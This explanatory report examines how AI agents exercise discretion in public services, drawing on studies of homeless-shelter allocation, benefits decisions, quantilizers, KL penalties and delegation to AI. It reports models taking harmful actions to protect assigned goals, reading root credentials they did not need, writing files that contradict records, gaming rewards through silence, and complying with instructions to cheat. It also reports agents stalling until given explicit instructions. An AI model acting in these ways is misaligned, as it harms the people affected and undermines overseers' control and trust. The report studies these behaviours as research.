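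A second experiment used ten pairs of household profiles from an earlier study of 458 lay people. The profiles were public, so the researchers could use eight larger models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, two of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Given only the household details, a model usually gave the same answer each time it saw a pair, but it favoured the needier household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. Given only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the household at higher risk, and the other seven models favoured the one at lower risk. Lay people had behaved in much the same way. GPT-4 at first declined to choose on the grounds that it was not qualified, and the researchers repeated the request until it chose.

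All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer test, by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, still used small ones (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), but it separates two faults. A model may give different rankings on different runs, or it may contradict itself within a run by putting A before B, B before C and C before A. If r is the share of all groups of three that form such a circle, the model's consistency in a large group is approximately

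ζ = 1 − 4r.

A model that chose at random would make circular choices in a quarter of the groups and score 0, while one that never contradicted itself would score 1.

In tests on the St. Louis households and a set of emergency patients, rankings became more stable between runs as the number of people grew, because each person took part in more comparisons. The rate of contradictions hardly changed, although in a standard statistical model of noisy comparisons it should fall, since most pairs in a large group are far apart and easy to order. Llama's judgments had the fewest contradictions on all four datasets, while Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four and the most contradictions on three. A stable ranking can therefore come from many contradictory judgments, and a family's place in it depends on how the method resolves them.

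### How caseworkers used their discretion

Human caseworkers in the same city also departed from simple rules, but not haphazardly. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, examined 12,546 placements from 2007 to 2014, before St. Louis adopted formal scores. There was no written formula to compare the decisions with, so they reconstructed one by training short decision trees (at most four yes-or-no questions in a row) to predict which service a household received. They treated the 3,065 placements that the trees got wrong, about a quarter of the total, as exercises of discretion.

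A more complex statistical model predicted the placements much better, scoring 95% for emergency shelter and 94% for transitional housing on the same scale, where 50% is chance. The best short trees scored 77% and 88%. Many of the apparent exceptions therefore followed patterns that the short trees missed. Caseworkers mostly made these exceptions for less vulnerable households. The 688 households that received transitional housing when the trees predicted a shelter bed stood to gain more from it than random groups of the same size, judging by their estimated risk of becoming homeless again. The 749 households that received a shelter bed when the trees predicted transitional housing did not lose noticeably more than random groups would have.

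These benefits are estimates, and predictable decisions aren't always fair. One of the simple rules favoured low-income men who were young or had phoned the hotline before. No caseworker ranked the same households twice, so the predictability of their decisions can't be compared directly with the models' run-to-run correlations. Experts in other fields can be less consistent. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), human experts and language models judged how well people could function and whether they needed long-term care. Neither group's decisions about care were significantly related to its own ratings of functioning.

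Caseworkers also have to ration their exceptions, because places are scarce and supervisors may object. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat this as a budget. A caseworker has k overrides left and τ periods in which to use them. When an override would bring a gain of Δ, she should use one only if

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods. The right-hand side is what an override is worth if she saves it. Suppose she has one override and two periods, and an override would do no good in half of all cases and bring an average gain of 10 in the other half. Saving it is worth 5, so she should use it now only for a gain of at least 5. It pays to wait longer when a few rare cases offer enormous gains than when all the gains are similar.

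Records from 2008 to 2014 partly fit this picture. Caseworkers were less likely to move someone down to a shelter bed when more households had left transitional housing in the previous week. An extra 4.4 departures, a typical variation, was associated with 19% lower odds of such a move. Overrides were also more common on Mondays and at the start of the fiscal year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

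The models in St. Louis had no such limit on exceptions. They compared two households at a time without knowing how many places were free, so nothing led them to save an exception for the household that most needed it. An agent would have such a limit only if its operator set one.

### Which causes carry over to agents

| Cause of the human gap | Frontline workers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce time | They have too many cases to consider each one properly | Changed: agents take shortcuts without a heavy caseload, and their reviewers are short of time |
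| Conflicting goals | Leaders want several things and do not rank them | Shared |
| Local knowledge | They know things about a case that leaders do not | Largely missing: agents know what is in the files |
| Own interests and values | They have careers, loyalties and moral views | Changed: agents have no career or clientele to protect, but they have priorities from training |
| Weak monitoring | Much of their work happens out of sight | Changed: software can record every step, but people still have to read the record |

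None of these studies gave an agent a long queue and a deadline, but there is evidence that agents take shortcuts without either. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models in four simulated public workplaces, such as a city office allocating a participatory budget and a hospital planning its staffing. The models had up to 50 turns each to work with the files. When asked to write a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the main records in only 50.0%. Some may have taken the request to mean a list of file names. Still, a clerk who summarised records without opening them would normally be in a hurry, and these agents had plenty of turns left.

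More time may not help an agent the way a smaller caseload helps a caseworker. Across all runs, agents spent 27.3% of their turns rereading files. In AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents exceed their authority, greater reasoning effort also made almost no difference.

AI agents face the same conflicting goals as human caseworkers, because the conflict is in the policy itself. Under federal guidance, St. Louis caseworkers were supposed to put the most vulnerable households first, but their agencies' funding depended on getting households out of homelessness for good. Caseworkers appear to have compromised by treating the most vulnerable in the standard way and looking for larger benefits among the rest. Seven of the eight models in *Street-Level AI* simply favoured households with better prospects once they had a prediction.

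People sometimes improve on a policy by departing from it, because they have local knowledge. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes how child welfare workers talk through ambiguous cases with colleagues and supervisors, and finds that language models do not replicate this process on their own. An agent also can't know about bruises or an empty kitchen unless somebody has written them down.

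However, the St. Louis evidence for local knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the statistical model that estimated each household's benefit used only recorded facts. An agent with the same records might learn to find the same households. Caseworkers may have improved their decisions further by using what they saw but never recorded, but the data can't show whether they did.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compares models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian laws, argues that a language model has no interests in the relevant sense and that its failures come from how it was built. On this account, a better contract can't correct them, so the operator has to choose suitable tasks and have people verify the results.

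In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain why the usual incentives fail with AI systems. Officials have a lasting concern for promotion, reputation and staying out of prison, whereas a developer can make an AI system respond to penalties and just as easily remove that response. A system without interests of its own may still serve someone else's, as when models replace the cloud service an operator has chosen with one they favour.

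Removing workers' values also has a disadvantage, because officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes report wrongdoing. Schmitz and Bryson warn that widespread use of similar AI systems could reduce this variety and leave public bodies less able to resist extreme policies. An agent that followed instructions perfectly would not have obstructed racial integration as the Boston housing staff did, but it also would not have treated outpatients early as the veterans' doctors did.

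The biggest difference between agents and the Boston office, with its missing files and unreported vacancies, is in monitoring. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) notes that algorithmic systems leave a continuous trail of decisions that managers can inspect. It also reports that once commanders in Brazil's environmental police could follow patrols on a screen, officers paid more attention to measurable things such as patrol frequency and less to their own reading of the situation.

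A complete log is useful only if someone reads it and can recognise a mistake. In the Romanian study, the check on the models' work detected how well it was structured but missed factual errors. A legislator short of time is likely to miss them too. The shortage of time that shaped Lipsky's welfare offices now affects the people who review the work more than the agent that does it.

### Where the discretion goes

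Computers were taking over frontline decisions long before language models. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described large public agencies where the officials who once dealt with individual clients had disappeared, leaving system analysts and software designers as the key actors. They thought information technology had brought the implementation of the law close to perfection, but they also asked what would become of the designers' discretion and how people with difficult cases would get due process. If a designer makes the software reject incomplete forms, that choice affects every applicant who submits one, not just the single applicant a caseworker's rejection would affect.

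An agent only partly fits this account. Conventional software applies the rules its designers wrote, but Kozachek and Srivastava point out that a language-model agent exercises discretion itself when the rules do not settle a case. In the shelter office, some choices would move up to the manager who writes the prompt and to the companies that make the model and the harness. The agent would still make other choices file by file, with no official present.

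Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion instead of removing it. In two Swedish municipalities, software handles routine applications for social assistance, while caseworkers decide the exceptions and help technical staff adjust the rules. Danish caseworkers receive a prediction of how long someone will be unemployed and discuss borderline cases together. In Valencia, a system flags suspicious public contracts, and inspectors decide what to do about them.

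The new arrangement can be harder to supervise. Danish caseworkers said that the predictions drew attention to easier clients, which worked against the aim of helping those in greatest need. Spanish inspectors found the warnings difficult to interpret and weren't sure who was responsible for acting on them. Goldsmith and Yang chose their cases to illustrate a concept, so the cases can't show how often discretion remains after automation. Most of the tools also advise an official or handle a narrow step, so the cases provide less evidence about an agent that sends the refusal letter itself.

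Even when an official signs the decision, an agent may have shaped it. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "discretionary micro-decisions" for an agent's choices about which information to include and how to present it. If an agent summarises a shelter application and leaves out a hospital letter, the caseworker who reads the summary still makes the decision, but without a fact that would have changed her mind. The paper argues that agents could make such choices but does not count how often they do. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues also looked through 1,304 papers on tests for agents and found no test that met all their requirements for public bodies, which include realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness.

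Agents given discretion can also leave the decisions to the person who delegated them. In 600 further runs, Kozachek and Srivastava told agents, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Excluding one model that they had to replace with a newer version, agents mentioned at least one pending decision in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. In 32%, they wrote in their reasoning that they needed an instruction. They had no way to send the user a question, so some of the agents that did nothing might have asked useful questions in a better harness. As it was, the worker would have had to notice that nothing had happened and then write out the task she had meant to delegate.

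By contrast, the replacement model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a pending decision in 87% of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. An operator who chose it would spend less time giving instructions but would have to spend more time checking the results.

### Whether an operator can close the gap

A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", and see the same problem in the objectives people write for AI systems. Even foreseeable situations take time to describe.

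Leaving a gap can therefore be sensible. Suppose writing a rule for an unusual type of application takes $50 of a manager's time. That type comes up once in 1,000 applications, and a wrong decision costs $500. If the worker would decide wrongly without the rule, it saves an average of 50 cents per application and pays for itself after 100 applications. An office that expects only 60 applications should not write the rule. Many more rules are worth writing for an agent that handles thousands of applications, though each additional rule can make a model follow the others less reliably.

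People manage with incomplete contracts because law, custom and a shared sense of what is reasonable fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can draw on these same sources. They wrote about reward functions, the numerical objectives that developers use in training, but prompts are incomplete too. Today's models have learned a great deal about law and custom from their training text, but they are least reliable on unstated requirements that apply only in special circumstances, which are the circumstances a contract is most likely to leave out.

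An operator has some advantages over an employer because it can rewrite a prompt in minutes, rerun the same files, record every step and switch models. This must cost far less than retraining or replacing a workforce, though none of these studies compares the costs. The Boston housing staff worked around a clear rule, whereas coding agents almost always followed one that the harness loaded automatically.

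Operators can also correct an agent's reading of a policy before it starts work. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied written policies with gaps that systematically led agents away from the real requirements. Ordinary memory systems treated the written policy as correct, so they reinforced the agents' mistakes and almost never succeeded in these cases. *PolicyBank* instead let the agent revise its understanding of the policy after corrective feedback in testing. In the best case, this closed 82% of the gap between the agent and a human who knew the true requirements. The method works only if somebody can supply the right answer.

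Choosing a different model can also close a gap, but it may open a new one. Kozachek and Srivastava report that their own university used their test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. Its data protection requirements and a preference for European models narrowed the choice to Apertus-8B and Mistral-Small-2603. With open instructions, Apertus produced something in 90.0% of runs, but in about half of all runs it wrote only generic filler. Mistral produced something in 3.3% of runs and never contradicted the records. The university chose Mistral, which reduced the risk of wrong documents, but the model mostly leaves the work to staff unless they give it a definite task.

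Cheap revision works best when somebody already knows the right answer and can see that the agent has missed it.

| Source of the gap | What revision can do |
|---|---|
| The office has a rule but left it out of the prompt | Closes the gap once somebody notices |
| The agent misreads a written policy | Closes most of it in situations like those in the tests |
| Rankings change from one run to the next | More comparisons make them steadier |
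| The model contradicts itself within a run | More comparisons do not help, though another model might |
| The important facts are not in the records | Nothing, until somebody records them |
| A situation arises that nobody foresaw | Corrects later cases but not the first |
| The office has not decided which goal comes first | Nothing, until it decides |

An agent that misjudges an unforeseen kind of case can do more harm than a single caseworker who makes the same mistake. The caseworker may handle two or three such applications before a colleague points out the error, while the agent could handle hundreds before anyone reads the log. Correcting the agent's prompt afterwards does not give a family back the place that went to someone else. The operator can limit the damage by having the agent set aside unfamiliar cases, if it recognises them.

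Undecided goals are even harder to deal with, because more testing can't reveal a preference the office doesn't have. Running the shelter agent a hundred times would show how it weighs a sick man against a family with children, but not how it should weigh them. The office could choose a weighting and write it down, but it may prefer not to, since the people who lose out would then have something to object to. Vague goals have long helped people with different aims agree on a programme, as they did in Oakland, and a manager who can leave the choice to an agent has even less reason to make it openly.

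## The argument that filled gaps moderate an operator's objectives

The choices an agent makes to fill gaps in its instructions may matter less if they are usually mild. Where nobody has decided what the agent should do, it might do roughly what a sensible person would, making a harsh or reckless objective softer in practice than the operator intended. Frontline workers sometimes have this effect, as the veterans' doctors did when they treated outpatients whom the rules excluded.

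### A simple model

One equation separates moderation from the two kinds of distortion:

result = g × objective + b + e

The objective is the change the operator wants, and the result is the change the agent makes. The multiplier g is the share of the objective the agent delivers, so moderation means g is below 1. The displacement b is the same on every run, while the scatter e varies between runs and averages zero.

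Suppose the head of a benefits office tells an agent to cut the approval rate from 90% to 50%, and wants the cut to fall evenly on all applicants.

| What the agent does | g | b | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts approvals by 20 points every time | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts approvals by 40 points every time, mostly among people with poor paperwork | 1 | Extra refusals for people with poor paperwork, fewer for everyone else | 0 |
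| Cuts approvals by anything from 0 to 80 points, averaging 40 | 1 | 0 | Between −40 and +40 |

The overall approval rate can hide displacement. If half the applicants have poor paperwork, a cut of 70 points for them and 10 for the rest averages 40. The office will see b, which is +30 for the first group and −30 for the second, only if it measures the two groups separately.

The office can't tell the three apart from a single run, because any of them could produce a cut of 20. It would have to vary the request and repeat it. If requests for 20 and 40 points produce average cuts of 10 and 20, g is 0.5 and b is zero. If they produce average cuts of 0 and 20, g is 1 and b is −20, so the agent matches each increase in the request in full but always cuts 20 points less than requested.

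A constant g gives little protection against a determined operator. If the agent always delivers half, the head of the office can get 40 points by asking for 80. Moderation restrains the operator only if the result levels off as the request grows, so g has to fall.

### Four premises and their weak points

The argument for moderation has four premises:

1. Goals leave much open.
2. Agents fill the gaps from ordinary human conduct.
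3. Ordinary conduct is milder than the extreme pursuit of one objective.
4. The operator does not override what the agent fills in.

If all four hold, agents will carry out extreme objectives less fully than their operators intended.

Most goals leave much open, but how much depends on the operator. "Reject every application with a missing page" leaves an agent very little to interpret. An operator with an extreme aim and a clear idea of how to achieve it can spell it out, so filled gaps have the least moderating effect on the operators who most need to be stopped.

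Agents do draw on ordinary human conduct, since they learn much of it, along with their default assumptions, from human writing. But developers also train them to finish tasks, and the resulting behavior can look quite unlike a careful employee's. GLM-5.3, for example, read root credentials that it did not need.

How mild ordinary conduct is depends on the person. A typical clerk who has to cut approvals will probably not forge documents, but may well lose patience with people who fill in forms badly. People also behave differently when they have a goal to defend. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tests models on 94 conflicts between an assigned goal and avoiding harm. In one environment, 76.8% of runs ended in either the harmful action or a refusal. The harmful action accounted for 59.0% of those, or 45.3% of all runs. The researchers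 chose situations that threatened the goal, so the figure doesn't apply to routine work, but it does show that a model trained largely on human writing can take extreme action to protect a goal.

The argument's weakest premise is that operators leave the agent's choices alone. An operator who wanted 40 points and got 20 will probably notice. They can then override the agent's default, for instance with a rule that the harness loads on every run. So ordinary moderation lasts only while the operator doesn't notice it, doesn't mind it or can't remove it.

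### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) turns the idea of borrowing restraint from ordinary people into a procedure with a provable limit on harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, presents it as a compromise between a human and a system that maximises a score. A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. Take a base distribution, which is a set of possible actions weighted by how likely a trusted person is to choose each one.
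2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the stated objective.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the distribution and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random from what remains, using the original weights.

With q = 1, the system imitates the trusted person. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the person might conceivably take.

The limit on harm follows from the third step. If the quantilizer keeps a tenth of the distribution, it has to multiply the remaining probabilities by ten to make them add up to 1. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the trusted person, so, provided harm is never negative,

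expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the base) / q.

If the base has an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.1, the limit is 0.01.

Suppose experienced caseworkers told to cut approvals are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the plan that cuts approvals the most is to delete all the difficult files. A maximiser would choose that plan every time, a caseworker would choose it once in 1,000 times, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it once in 100. If the plan were not among the 100 that cut approvals the most, the quantilizer would never choose it. The guarantee holds even if nobody has recognised the plan as harmful.

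A quantilizer also levels off, as a useful brake must. Suppose the caseworkers' plans would cut approvals by anything between 0 and 30 points, spread evenly. The best tenth would cut them by 27 to 30 points, or 28.5 on average, whether the head of the office asked for 40 or 80. Asking for more achieves nothing, and g falls from 0.71 to 0.36. To get larger cuts, the operator would have to change q or the base distribution, and a developer could lock both.

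MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. It also answers the objection that a system aiming only for "good enough" might hand its task to a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to meet that standard. A quantilizer avoids this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That was a safe assumption in 2015, but it is now normal for an office worker to pass a job to an AI agent.

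### Where the guarantee runs out

The limit on expected harm rises in proportion to the expected harm of the base distribution. If caseworkers' plans had an expected harm of 0.05, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that used them as its base could reach 0.5.

Repeated choices also weaken it. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps, and a caseworker would take each with an independent probability of one in 1,000. She would take both one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make each one ten times as likely, which raises the chance of both to one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. With ten steps, the factor could be ten billion. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at ten, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans, which is hard to apply to an agent that revises its plan after every tool call.

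Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified a less obvious gap. He divided the true value of an action into the stated score and an unstated part. The guarantee is useful when the unstated part can be very bad but only moderately good. If U is the stated score, k is the largest average unstated loss in the demonstrations, and c is the most that any action can gain in the unstated part, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

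(its expected U) − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

The last term arises because hidden benefits can conceal hidden harms. Suppose 90% of a caseworker's usual actions carry an unstated benefit of 1, such as a kind explanation to the applicant, and the other 10% carry an unstated harm of 9. The average is zero, so her conduct looks safe. But if the harmful tenth also cuts approvals the most, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only from that tenth and does an average harm of 9. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

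Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using human demonstrations as the base. In each game, a conventional learning system got a high stated score by doing something useless, such as trapping the ball between two bumpers in pinball. The quantilizers did better than these systems on the true objective in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better in one game at q = 0.01, though the guarantee did not apply to that game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, where the guarantee did apply. Carey attributes some of the difference between theory and practice to estimation, since the systems learned from a sample of demonstrations and could only approximate the intended distribution.

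### Why a trained agent is not a quantilizer

Developers already use something that resembles a quantilizer's restraint, namely the penalty in preference training for moving too far from the starting model. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where P(a) is the trained model's probability of an action, Q(a) is the starting model's, and the sum runs over all actions. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio of P to Q. KL only limits an average of the logarithms of those ratios, weighted by P, so a very large ratio on a rare action costs little.

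For example, suppose training raises the probability of one action from one in a billion to one in 100 and scales down all the others slightly. The action is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can have a divergence of up to 2.30, but it can never make an action more than ten times as likely. The trained agent would seem almost unchanged on average, but if the choice came up once in each of the shelter office's 400 files, it would take the action about four times.

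*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this matters. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper treats the reward used in training as the sum of true value and error. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, it falls at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

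They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can obtain an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than it was at the start. Suppose the starting model has a 1/t² chance of getting a reward above t. A trained model that gets a reward above 1,000 in 1% of its answers raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a divergence of about 0.08. If it gets a reward above 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers, the gain is about the same, but the divergence falls to about 0.0013. The model can therefore keep the same gain with almost no penalty by targeting rarer and more extreme errors.

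If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, the penalty works, and relaxing it lets true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test of Starling on random text was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found no way to raise the average reward much at low divergence. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised it by only about 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35.

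The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training might never find them. So the evidence gives little reason to think this failure was common in the chat models of 2024. Agents may be more vulnerable to it, because their rewards can come from results in the world instead of a model's score for a text. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would teach it to ignore very large gains and losses.

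One reply is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. At α = 1 it equals KL. As α rises, it penalizes large ratios more heavily, and *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that in the limit only the largest ratio counts, much as in a quantilizer. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed cap on this divergence with α above 1 limits how far the reward can rise.

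They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a deliberately heavy-tailed reward and used a stronger reward model to judge the true quality of its answers. With the KL penalty, judged quality rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. With α between 2 and 10, judged quality usually rose and levelled off. This was a stress test judged by another model, but it suggests that the choice of penalty can determine whether training preserves restraint.

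Best-of-n sampling is another option that needs no new training. A system draws n answers from a model and uses the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw, so choosing the best of ten plans has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A harness could do this today if the model that supplies the plans is a good enough base.

### Imitations of people

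That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a language model only approximates what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that in an unfamiliar situation a careful imitator must give some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. A system that pursues a reward can then find those actions and make them more likely. Their proof concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis. It shows that after any simple event that has never happened before, a policy can nearly maximise reward while staying close to the imitator. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because new situations keep arising.

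Their experiment used the language model Mixtral-8x7B to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, so that the student fell silent too. With a budget of 10, it did this part of the time. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none of it because a silent exchange is easy to predict.

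A KL of 10 corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent had stayed within its allowed distance from the model of people but had moved much further from how people actually behave. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the agent with the larger budget 88.7% of the time. Silence is a poor way to teach, though it is hardly extreme in the way that violence or greed is.

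A quantilizer with the same base would have the same weakness, since it multiplies whatever probability the imitation gives an action. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has in any plausible model of the person, and asks for help the rest of the time. If one plausible model of a caseworker gives a 2% chance of telephoning an applicant's former landlord and another gives zero, an ordinary imitator might settle on 1%, while this one uses zero. Nobody yet knows how to build it at a practical scale, and it might often need to ask for help in new situations.

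Some of today's moderation may come from limited ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective tends to produce a catastrophe, although simple or even random behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. If this is right, g could rise as agents improve, even if nobody changes their instructions.

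### What people ask of a machine

So far, this report has treated the operator's objective as fixed. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that it can change when people delegate. Their 13 experiments examined both what people request and what the humans or machines they delegate to then do.

In the first two studies, participants saw ten rolls of a die and received one cent for each point reported, so reporting only sixes earned 60 cents and honest reporting earned 35. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing an example dataset for it to learn from, or setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants, and those in the machine groups had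 to delegate. The second had 801, and about half of those offered a machine used it. The two studies had similar results.

| How participants reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with written rules | 75% |
| Through a machine, with example data | 50% |
| Through a machine, with a goal on a dial | 15% |

People were more likely to choose cheating the less precisely they had to describe it. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to a lower moral burden, since a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when you see a two".

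The dial set a target total between 35 and 60, and a simple algorithm, not a language model, changed individual rolls until they added up to it. The 15% therefore reflects what people wanted from the machine, not how an AI agent would interpret a vague goal. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who picked a position at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls directly, so the pattern does not depend on that strict threshold alone.

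The result matters for the moderation argument because a lower g may come with a larger objective. Suppose a manager would cut approvals by 20 points if she refused applications in person, but asks an agent for a 50-point cut because she doesn't have to specify who loses. If g is 0.5, the agent cuts approvals by 25 points, more than she would have cut them herself.

Plain language did not have the same effect as the dial. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine deputy. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with written rules, and requests to humans and machines did not differ significantly. The fourth study used a tax game in which participants earned money and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. They intended machine deputies to declare 82.9% of their income and human deputies 85.0%, a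 small but statistically significant difference. Since most people instruct agents in plain language, these results are better evidence of what they request than the dial results.

The larger difference was in compliance. Human deputies carried out only about 25 to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game, where GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% and Llama 3.3 with 79%. If every refusal counts as zero, g was roughly 0.25 to 0.4 for the human deputies and 0.6 to 0.95 for the models. These instructions asked for cheating fairly clearly, so they test refusal more than gap-filling. But refusing is a large part of how ordinary people moderate other people's objectives, and the models refused much less often.

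Köbis and colleagues also tried adding three kinds of warning to the prompt: a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. The most effective warning was the ban, placed at the end of the user's message. In the die game, any of the warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless they received the ban in that position, and an operator who wants the agent to cheat will not add it.

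The tax game repeats the comparison in a more realistic setting, with a charity that loses money. But the same team ran both games, and all four models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may refuse more often, so the compliance rates are a poor estimate for agents in late 2026. The findings about human requests don't depend on the models and should stay valid for longer.

### Restraint by training

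If agents do not pick up enough restraint from human text, developers can try to train it in. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls for this restraint when people try to seize power illegitimately. It argues that people who take power this way have needed "many hands" to help them, and that a model should refuse to help.

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, makes a similar argument about government. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear. Officials who obey such orders may face prosecution. A would-be dictator therefore depends on soldiers, police officers and administrators who may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that this safeguard would be lost with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to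 their principals and obey the law only to keep those principals out of trouble. They cite *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, which raises the same worry.

The joint-action arithmetic from Oakland shows why it matters that a plot needs many people. If it needs 30 officials and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If 30 copies of one model replace them and all make the same decision, the chance is 90%. Real officials influence one another, so 4% is too low, but copies of a model are surely more alike than a group of people. This similarity also means that if the developer has trained the model to refuse reliably, all 30 copies will refuse.

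Such a refusal differs from the moderation in the original argument. A law-following agent would refuse an order to falsify records, which makes g zero for that objective, but it could fully carry out a 40-point cut in approvals, which may be entirely lawful. An ordinary caseworker might have stalled on both. O'Keefe and colleagues defend the law as a standard partly because it is more legitimate than a company's choice of values, which is a good reason not to train agents to resist every policy that seems harsh. But restraint trained to that standard leaves most of an operator's ordinary objectives unmoderated.

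A restrained AI also has to compete with less restrained ones. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026), people choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that leaves them free to cheat. They then meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do well if both cooperate but each gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. Some people are selfish, and others are willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is, so even the willing ones may all cheat out of caution.

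The restricted AI solves this at first. Everyone can see which AI the other person uses, so choosing the restricted one is a credible promise. But this also lets selfish people identify its users and exploit them. In the model, types that earn more become more common over time, so the willing cooperators decline until hardly anyone wants the restricted AI. The restricted AI does better if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses the unrestricted one, because both types can then adopt the restricted AI, with nobody exploited.

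This is a theoretical result about interactions between users, and it depends on a change in people's preferences that could take a very long time. An operator may also choose a less restrained agent simply because it does more of what the operator wants. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose a deputy by its past die reports preferred the dishonest ones, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. O'Keefe and colleagues would remove that choice in high-stakes settings such as government by legally requiring agents to follow the law.

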